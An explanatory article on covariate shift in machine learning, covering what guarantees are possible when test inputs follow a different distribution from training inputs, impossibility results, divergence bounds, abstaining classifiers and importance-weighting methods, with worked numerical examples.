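# Covariate shift and learning with guarantees when test inputs come from a different distribution

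## What covariate shift is and what can be guaranteed under it

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a machine-learning model is used on follow a different distribution from the inputs it was trained on, while the rule that links an input to its label stays the same. Statisticians call an input variable a covariate. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) takes the definition from a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

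Many of the examples come from medicine. In *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, Kouw and Loog (2019) train a classifier to predict heart disease from age and cholesterol level, using patients of a hospital in Budapest, and apply it to patients of a hospital in Long Beach, California. The Budapest patients are younger on average, and the straight line that best separates the healthy from the sick among them fits the California patients poorly. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *Beyond Perturbations*. A system trained on lung scans made before 2019 may miss the abnormalities of COVID-19 because its training data contained none.

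Classical learning theory gives precise guarantees about how often a classifier will err on new inputs, provided those inputs come from the training distribution. When they don't, we must either assume something about the shift or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Risk, and the ways a distribution can change

Let P be the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs. A classifier h assigns a label to each input x, and its risk is the probability that this label differs from the true label y. This is the training risk R_P(h) when x comes from P and the test risk R_Q(h) when x comes from Q. The empirical risk, which is the fraction of the training sample that h mislabels, estimates R_P(h).

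Under covariate shift, the joint density of input and label changes from p(x)·p(y|x) in training to q(x)·p(y|x) at test time. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training on posts from one social media platform and testing on posts from another, where any given post expresses the same sentiment on both. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how often an input occurs at test time relative to training, so an input with w(x) = 9 occurs nine times as often at test time. Many correction methods use this ratio to weight the training examples.

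Two other kinds of shift are label shift and concept shift. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not, as when an infection becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the rule p(y|x) itself changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States. Goldwasser and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the rule, which most authors call concept shift.

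Learning without test labels requires some assumption about how the labelling rule can change. If the rule could change freely, every cat could become a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stayed the same, and no learner without test labels could detect the change. Covariate shift excludes this case by definition. It is harder to establish that a real application satisfies the definition, since Kouw and Loog point out that nobody can verify an assumption about p(y|x) without labels from the test distribution. They name sample selection bias, where the training data are a skewed sample from one underlying population, as a setting where the assumption does hold. This requires that the selection depended on the inputs alone.

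*Environment and Distribution Shift* shows why the proviso matters with the story of a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but found healthy men hard to recruit, so it used students on a university campus as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, all unrelated to the disease. The chapter describes this as extreme covariate shift, but strictly, the rule p(y|x) had changed along with the inputs. The company had selected by label, so nearly every older man in its data was sick, which is false of older men in general.

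### The ordinary guarantee and the step that fails

The baseline is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner has a concept class (a set of candidate classifiers) and n labelled examples drawn independently from P. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures how rich the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on the line have d = 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

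In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class makes no errors. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best classifier in the class. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the training sample. When Q = P and the setting is realizable, on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for ERM to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With n examples, the error is therefore about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed this factor with a majority vote over classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, matching the known lower bound up to constants. Agnostic learning needs more examples. Its bounds have ε² in the denominator, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic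 PAC Learning* (2026) recounts, so the excess error over the best classifier shrinks only like √(d/n). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error in the agnostic setting is about 3.2%, compared with an error of 0.1% in the realizable setting.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a finite class of N classifiers, one of them perfect.

1. Take any classifier whose training risk exceeds ε. It gets through n independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn).
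2. There are at most N such classifiers, so the chance that even one of them has a clean record is below N·e^(−εn).
3. Once n exceeds (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε, that chance is below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every classifier with a clean record has training risk at most ε, and ERM returns one of these.
4. The test inputs come from P too, so the test risk is also at most ε.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln N. The first three steps still hold unchanged when Q differs from P, but the fourth does not. The inputs on which h errs have probability at most ε under P, but Q may put any amount of probability on them, including all of it. More training data shrink the region's probability under P but do not limit its probability under Q. As *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states, a predictor of limited complexity that does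 well on the training data therefore need not do well on the test distribution under covariate shift.

### A two-group example

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, A and B, such as younger and older patients at two hospitals with different demographic mixes, the kind of case *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses to introduce the subject. P is 90% A and 10% B; Q is 10% A and 90% B. Nothing changes within each group.

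| | Error on A | Error on B | Training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 27.2% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 12% | 10.2% | 11.8% |

Each risk is a weighted average of the two group errors. For model 1 it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% in training and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2% at test time. Model 1 has less than half the other model's error in training but more than twice its error at test time. ERM picks model 1, and a larger training sample makes that choice more certain.

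If b is the share of group B, model 1 has risk 2% + 28%·b and model 2 has risk 10% + 2%·b. The two risks are equal near b = 31%, so a milder shift, such as one to 30% B, would more than double model 1's error but still leave it slightly below model 2's. A shift towards group A would lower model 1's error, so a mismatch between training and test distributions is not always harmful. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) goes further and gives concept classes that an efficient learner can learn from some training distribution but not from one identical to the test distribution.

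Changing the weights of a fixed set of groups is called sub-population shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists alongside covariate shift. The example is both kinds of shift if the group can be determined from the input. If it cannot, and the two groups follow different labeling rules, a new mix changes the label to expect for a given x, and the shift is no longer purely a covariate shift.

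The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training and test risk that any classifier in the class achieves. It is small only if a single classifier does well on both distributions. If the class held only these two models, the sums would be 32.0% and 22.0%, so λ would be 22.0%. Kouw and Loog note that when λ is too large, there is no guarantee that a classifier trained on P will do well on Q. Because λ depends on test labels, a learner without them has to assume that it is small.

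### Three meanings of "distribution-free", and the alternative

A distribution-free guarantee holds without assumptions on a distribution. Which distribution varies from paper to paper.

In PAC learning, the training distribution P is arbitrary and the test distribution Q equals P. Hanneke requires the guarantee to hold "under all possible data distributions". This is a strong demand on the learner, but it gives no protection against shift because the training and test data still come from the same distribution.

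Other work restricts P and leaves Q arbitrary. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) assumes that training inputs are Gaussian or uniform over strings of +1 and −1, but assumes nothing about test inputs. This allows efficient algorithms for several classes that previously had none without strong assumptions on Q.

Goldwasser and colleagues allow both P and Q to be arbitrary. So does *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), which notes that the two distributions may not even overlap. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "distribution-free" for this case and calls results with a fixed P "distribution-specific". The distribution-free case still assumes that the same rule labels the training and test inputs.

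The alternative is to choose a shift family in advance, which is a set of test distributions for which the guarantee must hold. Four kinds of shift family are common, and the two-group example gives a rough idea of their size.

- **A known density ratio.** The family has a single member. In the example w is 1/9 on group A and 9 on group B.
- **A bounded density ratio.** The family contains every Q with Q(x) ≤ M·P(x), an assumption that Kalai and Kanade find in much of the earlier theory. No region can gain more than a factor of M, so the test risk is at most M times the training risk. For model 1 and M = 9 the ceiling is 43.2%. With M = 5 the guarantee would not apply at all, because Q gives group B nine times its training weight.
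- **A ball around P.** The family contains every Q within some distance of P. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Test risk exceeds training risk by at most this distance, which in the example is 0.8 and leaves a nearly empty ceiling of 84.8%.
- **Mixtures of known groups.** The family contains every mix of A and B. The worst mix for either model is all B, with an error of 30% for model 1 and 12% for model 2.

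A narrower family of shifts allows a tighter bound but is more likely to exclude the real test distribution Q. If it does, a theorem about that family gives no guarantee for Q.

### What a learner may see and what it may promise

The learner always starts with labelled data from P. Settings differ in what it also gets from Q, and in the two-group example each addition changes what the learner can do.

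Without data from Q, the learner can only guard against the worst distribution in a declared family. If that family is all mixes of A and B, this means choosing model 2 and guaranteeing 12%.

With unlabelled data from Q, the learner can count how many test inputs fall in group B. The labelled training data give the error rate in each group, so the learner can compute both test risks without test labels, provided that the rule has stayed the same. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) describes this as the usual setting for covariate shift adaptation. It is common because test inputs are usually much cheaper to collect than their labels. Labels may even be off limits, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' example of a messaging platform whose training data are public messages and whose test data include private ones. The unlabelled test inputs do have to arrive before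 the decisions, which suits a daily batch better than a stream that needs instant answers. With a stream, the method may still flag mistakes in hindsight.

A few labels from Q allow a direct check of the error on test inputs. A hundred would almost always be enough to distinguish a 27.2% error from an 11.8% one, and they would also reveal a change in the rule if it was large enough to show in the errors. How much such labels help in general depends on how thinly P covers the regions where Q is dense. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, found that the benefit of test labels ranges along a continuum from little improvement in classification to dramatic improvement. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) gives comparable rates for classes of finite VC dimension, in terms of the numbers of labelled examples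 from P and from Q.

The most demanding guarantee is accuracy everywhere, which requires the classifier to answer on every input with R_Q(h) at most ε. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a distribution-free guarantee under arbitrary shift must either add structural assumptions or let the classifier decline to answer on some inputs.

A selective classifier may abstain on some inputs, which lets it guarantee accuracy on the ones it answers. Its rejection rate is the share of inputs on which it abstains. In the example, a classifier that uses model 1 on group A and abstains on group B answers wrongly on only 0.2% of test inputs, but it rejects 90% of them. A classifier that rejected everything would make no errors, so the guarantee must also limit rejection. PQ learning, the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, requires wrong answers on at most a share ε of inputs from Q and a rejection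 rate of at most ε on inputs from P, for arbitrary P and Q. The classifier above would fail this requirement for any ε below 10%, because it rejects group B, which makes up 10% of training inputs. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the model of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, the learner either rejects the whole test set or returns a classifier with low test error, and it must accept with high probability when Q = P.

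With a coverage guarantee, a method returns a set of labels for each input, and the true label lies in that set for at least a chosen share of test inputs, such as 90%. If the method returned model 1's single answer on group A and both possible labels on group B, its coverage under Q would be 99.8%, but nine in ten sets would be uninformative because they would contain both labels.

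## Why no learner can be accurate under every test distribution

Suppose that 80% of the test distribution Q falls on inputs that never occur under the training distribution P. Call these inputs the gap. Now take two labelling rules, f and g, that agree on every input P can produce and disagree on every input in the gap. Covariate shift holds under either rule, because each rule applies unchanged to training and test inputs. The labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs are the same under both rules, so the learner returns the same classifier h in both cases. With two possible labels, h matches exactly one of the rules at each input in the gap. Its errors under f and g therefore add up to at least 80%, and their average is at least 40%.

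A learner that predicts with f has no error from the gap if f is the true rule and 80% error if g is. Tossing a coin for each input there gives 40% error on average in either case. More data would not help, because the argument holds even for a learner that knows P and Q exactly. Giving the gap a tiny probability under P would help little. If that probability is one in a billion, a training sample of a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of containing none from the gap.

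The argument requires both rules to be possible, and a concept class can exclude one of them. Consider threshold classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1, which assign the label 1 below some cut-off t and the label 0 from t upwards. Suppose P covers only the lower half of the interval. If both labels occur in the training data, the cut-off must lie in the lower half, so every input in the upper half has the label 0. If every training input has the label 1, the cut-off could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the 40% floor applies again when 80% of Q lies in the upper half. This class has VC dimension 1 and contains the true rule, so the problem can occur even when the class is simple and realizability holds.

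### A bound on the test error

Some guarantee is possible if Q stays close to P. Total variation is one measure of closeness, but it compares the probabilities of all events, including many that have no bearing on any classifier's errors. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that considers only the relevant events. For every classifier h in a concept class H,

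R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

Here d_HΔH is the HΔH distance (read "H delta H"). Any two classifiers in H disagree on some set of inputs, which has a probability under P and a probability under Q. Half the HΔH distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of classifiers. Let h\* be the classifier in H that attains the joint error λ = R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*).

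The proof takes four steps.

1. Wherever h errs, either h\* errs too or the two disagree. So R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + Q(h ≠ h\*), where Q(h ≠ h\*) is the probability of disagreement under Q.
2. The classifiers h and h\* are one of the pairs in the definition of the distance, so Q(h ≠ h\*) ≤ P(h ≠ h\*) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q).
3. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so P(h ≠ h\*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h\*).
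4. Putting these together gives R_P(h) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q) + R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*), and the last two terms are λ.

No step uses covariate shift. If the labelling rule changes between training and test, the change shows up in λ.

In the two-group example with models 1 and 2, λ was 22.0%. The HΔH distance depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose there are two labels and the models' mistakes overlap as much as possible, so that they disagree on 8% of group A and 18% of group B. The probability of disagreement is then 9.0% under P and 17.0% under Q. Half the HΔH distance is the difference, 8.0 points, which is a tenth of the total variation. The bound for model 1 is 4.8% + 8.0% + 22.0% = 34.8%, compared with a true test risk of 27.2%. The bound for model 2 is 40.2%, compared with a true test risk of 11.8%.

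Both bounds are valid, but they rank the models in the wrong order because the distance and λ are the same for every classifier in the class, so only the training risk differs between them. The bound can justify ordinary training, but it cannot be used to find a better classifier for Q. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) therefore suggests reading such results as an account of when adaptation is unnecessary.

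### Estimating the terms

The training risk comes from labelled training data, and unlabelled inputs from P and Q are enough to estimate the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues treat estimating the distance as a classification problem. They label every training input 0 and every test input 1, then look for the region of disagreement between two classifiers in H that best separates the two groups. If the best separation has an error rate of e on equal numbers of both, the distance is 2(1 − 2e). An error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives a distance of zero, and an error rate of 10% gives a distance of 1.6.

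The published bound adds a statistical margin of error to the estimate, equal to 4·√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) for m unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, this margin is 57 percentage points for 10,000 inputs and 6.9 points for a million. Worst-case margins like this are often pessimistic, but a certificate has to include them.

Finding the best separation is also computationally intractable for most useful classes. A heuristic search that misses the best separation underestimates the distance, so a guarantee based on that estimate may not hold. TDS learning avoids this search by using tests that run efficiently for particular training distributions.

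The term λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data because it depends on test labels. Most of the later bounds have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of learning bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

### The discrepancy distance

The HΔH distance applies to classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalized it to other losses, such as the squared error of a numerical prediction. For a loss L, their discrepancy distance is

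disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_P[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_Q[L(h(x), h′(x))]|,

where E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. With squared error, it measures how much the average squared difference between two predictors can change from P to Q. For classification error it equals half the HΔH distance.

They also derived a bound without λ. Let h_P be the best classifier in H on P, and h_Q the best on Q. Then

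R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + P(h ≠ h_P) + disc(P, Q) + P(h_P ≠ h_Q).

The new bound can be much tighter. If P = Q and the best classifier in H has 10% error, the bound with λ gives 10% + 0% + 20% = 30% for that classifier, while the new bound gives the correct 10%. For model 1 in the two-group example, the new bound gives 11.8% + 0% + 8.0% + 9.0% = 28.8%, down from 34.8%. But neither bound is always smaller, and finding h_Q and its error still requires test labels.

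Mansour and colleagues also proposed weighting the training points to minimize their discrepancy from the test sample. For threshold classifiers on a line, the best weighting gives each training point the share of test inputs that lie between it and the next training point. Suppose the training points are at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and that of ten test inputs, one lies between 0.1 and 0.3, seven between 0.3 and 0.9, and two above 0.9. The weights are then 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The discrepancy is still 0.7, because seven of the ten test inputs lie in an interval with no training points. In general, if two classifiers in H disagree exactly on a region without training points, no weighting can bring the discrepancy below the share of test inputs in that region. If the gap in the opening example is such a region, the discrepancy is at least 80% under any weighting.

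### Which assumptions are enough

The bound guarantees learning when the input distributions are close and λ is small. Many methods also assume covariate shift, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption cannot replace either condition for any learner without test labels.

| Assumptions | Enough for learning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
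| Small HΔH distance and small λ | Yes | The divergence bound |
| Small HΔH distance and covariate shift | No | No single classifier may do well on both distributions |
| Small λ and covariate shift | No | The training data may leave the test region undetermined |

An example shows why closeness and covariate shift are not enough. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line are assigned alternately to Q and P, starting with Q, and H is the class of threshold classifiers. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of training and test points in any interval differ by at most one, so half the HΔH distance is only 0.001. Suppose also that every training point has the label 0. One possible labeling rule gives all test points the label 0, and another gives them all the label 1. Both rules satisfy covariate shift because no point belongs to both distributions.

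The learner receives the same data under either rule, and its two possible test errors add up to 100%. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude from this that for any learner and any sample sizes, one of the rules leads to a test error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%. The example also shows why λ cannot be checked. It is 0 if the test labels are all 0, because one threshold then fits everything, and 0.999 if they are all 1. The data are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them can show which value is correct.

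Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) observe in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that most deep-learning algorithms for this setting are heuristics that try to align the training and test distributions, possibly in a learned feature space. Alignment can fail even when it reduces the distance between the distributions to zero. Suppose the features match test cats with training dogs and test dogs with training cats. A classifier could then be right on every training picture and wrong on every test picture, with λ at 100%.

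The threshold example at the start of this section shows that small λ and covariate shift are not enough to guarantee accuracy. The true rule belongs to the class, so λ is 0, yet the training data do not determine the labels in the upper half. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use a more elaborate construction that also shows a weakness of reweighting, the practice of counting some training examples more heavily so that the training inputs resemble the test inputs.

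In this example, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 1 up to 0.97, 0 from 0.97 to 0.99, and 1 again in the last hundredth, where all the test inputs lie. The learner uses a threshold classifier, which labels inputs 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. No cut-off fits the training data perfectly. The best is 0.97, which is wrong only in the last hundredth and has a 1% training error, so ordinary training labels every test input 0. Reweighting shifts all the weight to the last hundredth, where the training labels are 1, so the resulting classifier labels every test input 1.

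Reweighting lowers the test error from 100% to 0% if the test labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. The joint error is small in both tasks, at 2% and 1%. As described, the task with test labels of 0 would violate covariate shift, because the same inputs would be labeled differently in training and testing. The full construction avoids this by alternating training and test points within the last hundredth, as in the earlier example. Both tasks then satisfy covariate shift, and the learner cannot tell them apart.

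Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a reason to take the harmful task seriously, even though its labels flip between neighbouring points and it may look contrived. When the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input will rarely appear in both the training and the test data. Covariate shift only requires equal inputs to have equal label probabilities, so in that case it places almost no constraint on what the learner sees. The success of reweighting then depends on a separate assumption, that nearby inputs have similar labels.

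### How the sample grows with the number of possible inputs

In these examples P and Q do not overlap. A bounded density ratio excludes such cases, but Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that learning can remain very expensive even then. They assumed covariate shift, a density ratio of at most 2, and a known class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution. By the theorem as Ben-David states it, for every finite set X of possible inputs there is such a class for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the training and test samples together contain fewer than

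√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|)

inputs, where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below one half. With 100 yes-or-no features, |X| is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. For ε = δ = 10%, the minimum is then about 870 trillion inputs. When Q = P, a class of VC dimension 1 needs only a few dozen examples for the same guarantee, ignoring constants.

The result is consistent with the rule that a density ratio of at most 2 limits the test risk to twice the training risk, because that limit is useful only if the learner can make the training risk small. Ben-David notes that if the class contained a perfect classifier for P, ERM on the training sample would be enough, without any test inputs. In the theorem, the perfect classifier is for Q, and every classifier in the class may do badly on P. If the lowest training risk in the class is 25%, the limit on the test risk is an uninformative 50%.

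The square root is similar to the one in the birthday problem, where repeats start to appear once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. With far fewer inputs than that, a learner has little chance of seeing the same input in both samples, at least when inputs are about equally likely.

Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which sample sizes close to the lower bound are enough, and most of the sample can be unlabelled test inputs. The number of labelled training examples needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, so unlabelled test data are provably useful. But the total sample size needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, so learning is practical only when that set is fairly small.

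### Replacing the worst case with an average

All these results concern the worst-case labelling rule. Dong and colleagues argue that this gives too much weight to hard but rare cases, so they study the average case instead. In their model, P, Q and the labelling rule are drawn jointly from a distribution π that the learner knows. The best possible learner uses the data to calculate the probability of each label at each test input and chooses the most likely one.

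In the opening example, suppose the learner knows the labels outside the gap. If π makes f and g equally likely, the best achievable error is 80% × 50% = 40%. If f is 95% likely, it is 80% × 5% = 4%. Dong and colleagues also derive a lower limit on any learner's error from the average entropy of the test labels given the data, a measure of how uncertain those labels remain. With entropy in bits, their formula gives 32% when f and g are equally likely, below the exact 40%.

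The average case is often closer to how people reason about real applications, since they don't expect every cat outside the training set to be a dog. But someone has to choose π, and the training data cannot correct a mistaken belief about whether f or g is likelier, because the data have the same probability under both. If the true rule is g, a learner that gave f a probability of 95% will be wrong on the whole gap.

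### Ways out

Restricting Q is one way to escape the impossibility. A limit on the density ratio rules out the gap, since Q can give no probability to inputs that never occur under P. If total variation is limited to 10 percentage points, at most 10% of Q can lie in the gap, and the lower bound on the average error falls from 40% to 5%. As the sample-size theorem shows, such restrictions may still have to be combined with an assumption about the labels. Ben-David reports a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each test input the label of the closest training input. The guarantee holds when P is not too sparse where Q is dense and nearby inputs rarely have different labels. The error is then at most twice the best achievable, plus a term for nearby inputs whose labels differ and a term that shrinks like m^(−1/(k+1)) for m training examples with k numerical features. With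 10 features, halving that last term takes 2,048 times as much data.

A more direct approach is to label some test data. A new user of a spam filter, for example, may mark a few messages by hand. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse learners that minimize α times the error on labelled test data plus (1 − α) times the error on training data. The true value of this mixture differs from the test risk by at most (1 − α)·(½·d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ). In the two-group example the second factor is 30.0 points, so the difference is at most 15 points for α = 0.5 and 3 points for α = 0.9. But a larger α makes the result depend more on the small labelled test sample, so the best α balances the noise in that sample against the mismatch between P and Q.

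A learner can still abstain when Q is arbitrary and no test labels are available. In the opening example, a classifier that answers only on inputs that P can produce never has to choose between f and g. It rejects 80% of test inputs but no training inputs, so it meets both requirements of PQ learning if it is accurate on the inputs it answers.

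## Reweighting the training data to match the test inputs

If P covers every input that Q can produce, the training data include every kind of test input, but in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects the proportions by counting each training example w(x) times, where w is the density ratio. Shimodaira proposed this in 2000 for models fitted by maximum likelihood, and it has become the standard response to covariate shift.

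### From training examples to test risk

Let L(h(x), y) be the loss of a classifier h on an example (x, y). For instance, the loss could be 1 if h predicts the wrong label and 0 otherwise. The derivation takes three steps.

1. By definition, R_Q(h) is the integral of q(x)·p(y|x)·L(h(x), y) over all inputs and labels.
2. Since q(x) = w(x)·p(x), this equals the integral of p(x)·p(y|x)·w(x)·L(h(x), y).
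3. The product p(x)·p(y|x) is the density of a training example, so the integral is an average over the training distribution.

The result is the importance-weighting identity:

R_Q(h) = E_P[w(x)·L(h(x), y)].

A learner can therefore estimate the test risk by averaging w(x)·L over its labelled training sample, then choose the classifier with the lowest average. In the two-group example, with weights of 1/9 and 9, the identity gives a test risk of 0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 30% = 27.2% for model 1 and 11.8% for model 2. With enough data, weighted ERM picks model 2.

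Step 1 uses the training rule p(y|x) for test inputs, which is valid under covariate shift. If the rule has changed, the weighted average estimates the error h would make on the test inputs under the training rule.

Step 2 requires Q's support (the set of inputs it can produce) to lie inside P's. If 80% of Q's probability is on inputs that P never produces, the weighted average leaves out all errors on those inputs, so it can be zero for a classifier that is wrong on 80% of test inputs. The true weights average 1 under P when the support condition holds but only 0.2 here, so computing their average would expose the problem. However, many estimation methods force the average to be 1, which hides it. When the condition fails, reweighting can also do harm, as in the earlier threshold task.

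### Estimating the weights

Sometimes the way the data were collected determines the weights. If a study tested half of a hospital's younger patients but only a tenth of its older ones, each older patient in the study should count five times as much as each younger one. Survey statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) traces it to 1952.

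More often, the learner has to estimate w from unlabelled inputs. It could estimate p and q separately and divide, but density estimation is hard with many features, and dividing magnifies errors wherever p is small. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

One way to estimate the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is to train a classifier, such as logistic regression, on m_P training inputs and m_Q test inputs to predict the probability c(x) that x came from the test set. Near x, the two sets contribute inputs in proportion to m_P·p(x) and m_Q·q(x), so for a perfect classifier the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal (m_Q/m_P)·w(x). Multiplying the odds by m_P/m_Q gives the weight. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, group B contains 100 training inputs and 900 test inputs, so c = 0.9 and the weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

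The model's probabilities must be accurate for this, and a low error rate does not guarantee that they are. Raising c from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the weight, from 99 to 199. A very flexible model might memorize which set each input came from. Then c would be close to 0 on every training input, and so would the estimated weights.

Kernel mean matching chooses weights so that the averages of many features are the same for the weighted training inputs as for the test inputs. Matching a single average is not enough. Suppose the training patients are aged 30, 50 and 70, and the test patients are 60 on average. Splitting the weight equally between the patients aged 50 and 70 gives an average of 60, but so does putting a quarter on the patient aged 30 and the rest on the one aged 70. The average squared age differs, however, at 3,700 for the first weighting and 3,900 for the second. A kernel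 is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and with a suitable kernel the method matches infinitely many such averages. Its results depend on settings such as the width of the kernel. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that cross-validation cannot choose these settings directly, because the method produces weights only at the training inputs and not at held-out ones.

Their own method, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), produces a weight for any input. It works as follows.

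1. Model the ratio as ŵ(x) = α₁K(x, c₁) + … + α_bK(x, c_b), where each K(x, c) is a Gaussian bump centred on a test input c and no α is negative. Test inputs make good centres because w is largest where Q is dense and P is sparse.
2. Treat ŵ(x)·p(x) as an estimate of q(x). Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from q, a standard measure of mismatch between densities, is a constant minus the average of log ŵ(x) under Q. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the average of log ŵ over the test inputs.
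3. Require ŵ to average 1 over the training inputs. Otherwise the method could improve its score without limit by scaling ŵ up.
4. Choose the width of the bumps by cross-validation on the test inputs, using the average of log ŵ on held-out ones as the score.

The optimization problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. In the two-group example, with weight a for group A and weight b for group B, KLIEP maximizes 0.1·ln a + 0.9·ln b subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1. The solution is a = 1/9 and b = 9. Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the best available ratio at a rate of 1/√n when the set of bumps is fixed, and slightly more slowly when the bumps depend on the sample. Their proof assumes that the true ratio lies between two positive constants.

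Lang and colleagues weight the training data without fitting a ratio. For each of the m test inputs, they add 1/m of the total weight to the nearest training input, which amounts to predicting with the nearest neighbour's label. They prove that the resulting estimate of a test average has error of order 1/√n, without a parametric model for either the weights or the labels. The basic version assumes, among other things, that the expected squared distance to the nearest training input shrinks faster than 1/n. For inputs spread over k features, this squared distance typically shrinks like n^(−2/k), so the assumption holds for one feature and fails for two or more.

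### How errors in the weights reach the risk

If the learner uses estimated weights u in place of w, its estimate of the test risk of h is off by E_P[(u − w)·L] on average. Since the loss is at most 1, this error is at most E_P|u − w|, the average error in the weights. Ignoring sampling error, a classifier that minimizes the u-weighted risk has a test risk at most 2E_P|u − w| above that of the best classifier in the class.

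Errors in the weights do less damage when they don't change the ranking of classifiers. Suppose an estimator gave group B a weight of 6 instead of 9 and raised group A's weight to 0.44 to keep the average at 1. The weighted risk would fall from 27.2% to 18.8% for model 1 and from 11.8% to 11.2% for model 2. The learner would underestimate model 1's test risk by 8.4 points but still correctly pick model 2, as it would whenever group B's share of the total weight exceeds the break-even point of 31%.

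### The cost in variance

Even perfect weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise, and it equals n/E_P[w²] for weights that average 1. In the two-group example,

E_P[w²] = 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11,

so 1,000 training examples are worth about 123. Only about 100 of them come from group B, and these carry 90% of the weight. If the learner divides by the sum of the weights, its estimate of model 1's test risk has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points from 1,000 labelled test examples. Discarding examples at random to match Q would do slightly worse. It would keep every example from group B and one in 81 from group A, which leaves about 111.

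Even when the maximum weight is large, reweighting may barely reduce the effective sample size. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) compares two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. Their density ratio grows without limit far from the centre, but inputs that far out are extremely rare under both distributions. The mean squared weight is only 1.0025, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size above 997.

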